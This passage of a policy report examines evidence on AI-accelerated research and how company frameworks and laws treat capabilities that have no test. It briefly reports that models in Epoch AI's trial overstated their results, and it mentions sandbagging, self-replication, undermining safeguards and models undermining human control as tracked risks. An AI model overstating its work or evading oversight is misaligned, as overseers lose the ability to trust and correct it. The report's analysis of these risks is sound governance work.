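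The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the inputs are so uncertain. If the October staff were six times as fast, not 12, the implied pace would be about 1.7 and Anthropic would be below its threshold. An error of that size is plausible, given how badly developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect. The calculation is more useful for interpreting surveys. In February the typical respondent's answer implied a pace only about 20 percent faster than before, which was consistent with Anthropic's view that progress had been roughly steady.

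### Google DeepMind's steady trend and a direct test

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

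Google DeepMind had a high share of AI-written code without measuring any acceleration, which shows that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of progress. This doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently and their indices may contain different tasks. Google DeepMind's position may also have changed quickly. In an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

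Epoch AI tested more directly whether models could do a researcher's most difficult work. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues had also fallen short on the research itself.

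These results are strong evidence that the models tested could not replace leading researchers. They are only weak evidence about acceleration, because a researcher who has all the ideas can still work much faster if AI programs and runs the experiments. Anthropic could therefore be close to doubling its pace with models that would fail Epoch AI's test badly. The test also went out of date quickly, because two newer models already knew of the human method. They did better without fully solving the task, but Epoch AI could no longer tell how much they would have invented. A fair repeat requires a new discovery that is not in any model's training data.

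### Evidence that could have settled the question earlier

Anthropic could have improved the February survey with almost no extra effort. METR recommended letting staff state any percentage or adding an option such as "below 1 percent", using neutral wording, asking more people and recording how long each had used the model. Anthropic would then have known whether its employees thought the chance was 1 percent or 40 percent. It would still have had to decide how far to trust their estimates, but it might have looked more closely at why five people first gave higher answers instead of asking them to clarify.

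A few trials of a direct test like Epoch AI's would have told Anthropic more about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher than a saturated benchmark did. Anthropic has many unpublished research results, so it could give a model the question behind one of them and compare the model's solution with the researchers' own, as long as it kept those results out of the training data.

No test of that kind could have settled the question of pace. METR suggested tracking research spending and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing power a new method needs to achieve the same result. Anthropic had already made a similar comparison in February, when it estimated how much more computing power an old model would have needed to match a new one, but it had low confidence in the estimate.

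Scores on Epoch AI's index could have shown the acceleration by the summer of 2026, but not much sooner. The old trend was 15.5 points a year and the new one is 28.8, so the gap between them grows by about 1.1 points a month. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, four months after October 2025, the gap would have been about 4 points. The index's margin of error for a single recent model is about 3 points, so one unusually good model could have produced the same result. By August 2026 the gap would have been about 11 points, which is much harder to explain that way.

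Establishing that the pace had exactly doubled would take far longer, because accelerations of 1.8 times and 2 times differ by only about 3 points over a year. A company that waits for clear evidence of a doubling will therefore learn of it long after it has happened. It would be safer to prepare the extra precautions at an acceleration of about 1.5 times, which is easier to distinguish from no acceleration and leaves time to respond.

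To find out how much of the acceleration AI was causing, Anthropic could have given each new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others. Comparing what the teams achieved in that month would provide better evidence than staff polls. But the experiment would be slow and expensive, since teams share code and ideas, a month is short for research, and people who rely on AI dislike working without it, as METR found when it repeated its trial with developers.

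By August, however, Anthropic had much of the evidence that outsiders needed. It had scores for unreleased models and a central estimate that the pace had increased by a factor of just under two, and it thought the true figure might be higher. It could have published that estimate with a range and its probability that the pace had doubled. Those figures would have revealed little about its research methods, and readers would have learned that the odds of a doubling were nearly even without waiting for METR's assessment in November.

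## What company frameworks and laws ask for when no test exists

Anthropic both set its research threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it. Other developers have similar freedom, within limits that California and the European Union recently set. The rules differ on capabilities that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI keeps them off its main list until someone can build a test, Google DeepMind may list them provisionally, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to look for them. American laws mainly require a developer to publish a plan and follow it.

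### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes when the company must test for a danger and hold back a model. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
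4. **Net new.** Without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same resources.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it from following.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs security controls and, for most kinds of risk, safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold it also needs safeguards during development.

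If a capability falls short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI may make it a "research category". The five categories are working autonomously for long periods, sandbagging, replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them and to publish summaries where feasible. It sets no level of ability in these categories that would by itself stop a release.

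The rule exists because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But a capability can be dangerous even if nobody can measure it. The rule also discourages companies from building good tests for research categories, because a good test could create a new duty to add safeguards.

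The framework partly fills this gap. For example, if a model can sandbag, OpenAI plans to work around this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The second criterion can also be met before a test exists, because OpenAI only has to be able to build one. Once OpenAI tracks a capability, it can act without a conclusive result, as it did with ChatGPT agent. A missing test therefore matters most when OpenAI decides what to track.

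OpenAI's most disputed omission is persuasion, which it removed from the framework in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had nonetheless reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It did not cite measurement as a reason. The invented fraud model would probably not meet that definition either, because it would have to defraud 100 million people of $2,000 each to cause $200 billion in damage.

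### How Google DeepMind adds a risk area

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not require a capability to be measurable. Version 3.1, from April, covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research combined with misalignment. Google looks for other areas using its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may then change the areas. The framework does not specify what evidence would oblige Google to add an area, or how quickly.

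Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 and still calls the threshold "exploratory" because research on it is at an early stage. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company has developed new evaluations for it that involve human participants. A developer can therefore name a danger and set a provisional threshold while still working out how to measure it.

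The framework also allows for judgment about individual models. Alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments as well as test results, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Under one of its new, lower thresholds, inconclusive evidence is a reason for more precautions, because the threshold applies when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

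The framework is weak outside its four areas because a model that reaches none of the listed levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Google's other safety policies might catch an unlisted danger, but this one would not. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment.

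### Scores for finding unknown risks

SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent if it does not mention a practice, 10 percent if it barely acknowledges the practice, and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them all.

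| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| Identifying risks of all kinds | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Finding previously unknown risks | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal unknown risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed, and none firmly committed to using red-team findings to update its threat models.

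The study's criteria call for both practices, starting with open-ended red-teaming. The researchers also want companies to make firmer commitments, accept independent oversight and explain changes to their frameworks. They calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall. Copying would not help much with unknown risks, because no company has a good practice for them.

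These scores measure written promises, so a company that searches widely without promising to would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Some of the documents have changed since the study, which graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic (2026) now lists version 3.4. In its current version, Google promises to keep looking for new risk areas but gives little detail about how, so it would probably still score low on this point.

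### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or society. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The code applies only to companies that sign it, but other developers still have to show that they comply with the Act (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

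Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also use a structured process to look for others, considering public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each systemic risk they identify, the code requires several kinds of work:

- **Evidence beyond model tests.** Developers gather information from sources such as research literature, incident records, forecasts and expert panels.
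- **Model evaluations.** These must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior as well as tests of known abilities.
- **Risk modeling.** Developers describe how the model could lead to harm and analyze those scenarios.
- **Risk estimation.** They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.

The code therefore covers most of the methods in the earlier sections. It also allows for risks that are hard to measure. Developers must define measurable risk levels for the four listed risks, but they may use different criteria for any other risk if measurable levels would be unsuitable.

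OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both the EU code and California law. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier. It also sets a lower bar for severity, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four listed risks. It is still developing an approach to the fourth, manipulation, which it has not divided into levels and prefers to monitor after release. Monitoring can reveal tactics that test designers did not anticipate, but only after people have started using the model, and it can't cover copies that run on other people's computers. Nuclear weapons also appear in the list of risks, but the levels that require stronger safeguards describe only biological and chemical threats.

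The requirement to look beyond the list also depends on the developer, which carries out the search and decides whether a new risk is systemic. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes skipping the search riskier, but a regulator will still find it hard to prove that a developer should have noticed a danger nobody had described.

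### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds and choose safeguards. Before releasing a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

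New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Delaney and colleagues say that its amended text is substantially identical to California's law, and that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan a company must publish and follow.

Neither law requires a validated test. A developer without one could comply by promising either to consult experts or to wait until a test exists. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a developer that promises less has a lower risk of being fined. Large developers under the California law have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

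The laws also limit which dangers count. In California, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An influence campaign directed by people could therefore fall outside California's law, though the EU code covers it.

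The fraud model comes closer to meeting the definition, because the criminal only starts it and the law counts theft by deception. To meet it, the model would have to defraud more than 500,000 people at $2,000 each, which would take about 4.6 million attempts at its estimated success rate. It is unclear whether so many separate calls would count as one incident. If they did, the developer would have to address the risk in its framework even if it had no test of telephone fraud.

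### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
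| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these commitments specifies how to assess a capability that has no test. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own procedure, but would not find a danger the procedure left out. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering making the accord binding. That would make the audits harder to avoid, but the accord would still not specify how to look for new dangers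 unless the government added rules for doing so.

A separate voluntary arrangement lets the government test models itself. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that companies can submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release. That may be long enough to run existing tests or collect a short round of expert estimates, but it is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's.

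### Who should judge

Outsiders can rarely check an expert's estimate, so who makes the judgment matters most when no test exists. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Company leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to. Many companies have fewer internal checks. In SaferAI's study, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

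Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem and thought companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold.

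The survey is better evidence about who should write the rules than about who judges models most accurately. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The main candidates for applying a threshold to a particular model each have a different weakness.

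| Judge | Access | Independence | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Widest, including unreleased models | Lowest | Days | Their employer benefits from a release |
| Hired reviewers | Whatever the developer agrees to | Moderate | Days to months | They may want to be hired again |
| Government institute | Depends on law or agreement, but can include classified information | High from the company, lower from politics | Weeks or more | The government may want the model for its own use |
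| Standing panel of experts | Whatever evidence the panel receives | High if the company does not choose the members | Days or weeks, once recruited | Some members may work with AI companies |

Staff know the model best, but their employer decides what to ask them and how to interpret the answers, as Anthropic did with its survey. Outside reviewers can correct for this only if they see enough. During its 11-week review of Anthropic, METR saw more than the public did, but few developers could delay every release that long. It also matters who pays the reviewers. Anthropic did not pay METR, whereas each company under the White House accord will hire its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's own firm sells AI assurance services.

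The EU code generally requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own staff. They may rely on their own staff alone if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter most for new capabilities, because few people are qualified to assess them.

A government institute is the natural judge when the evidence is classified, as with nuclear weapons. For other untested capabilities, it is probably best for the developer's staff to assemble the evidence and for a standing panel to estimate the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Because its members would already be recruited and trained, the panel could avoid much of the delay of a new expert study. It would also build a record of predictions that outsiders could check. At $300 an hour, ten members who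 each spent ten hours on a model would cost $30,000 in fees.

Company leaders would still decide what to do, but they would have to publish their reasons if they rejected the panel's estimate. The panel would need access to confidential evidence, and someone other than the developer would have to appoint its members. Nobody has compared how accurately such a panel and developers' own staff judge dangerous AI capabilities, so the argument for the panel is its independence.
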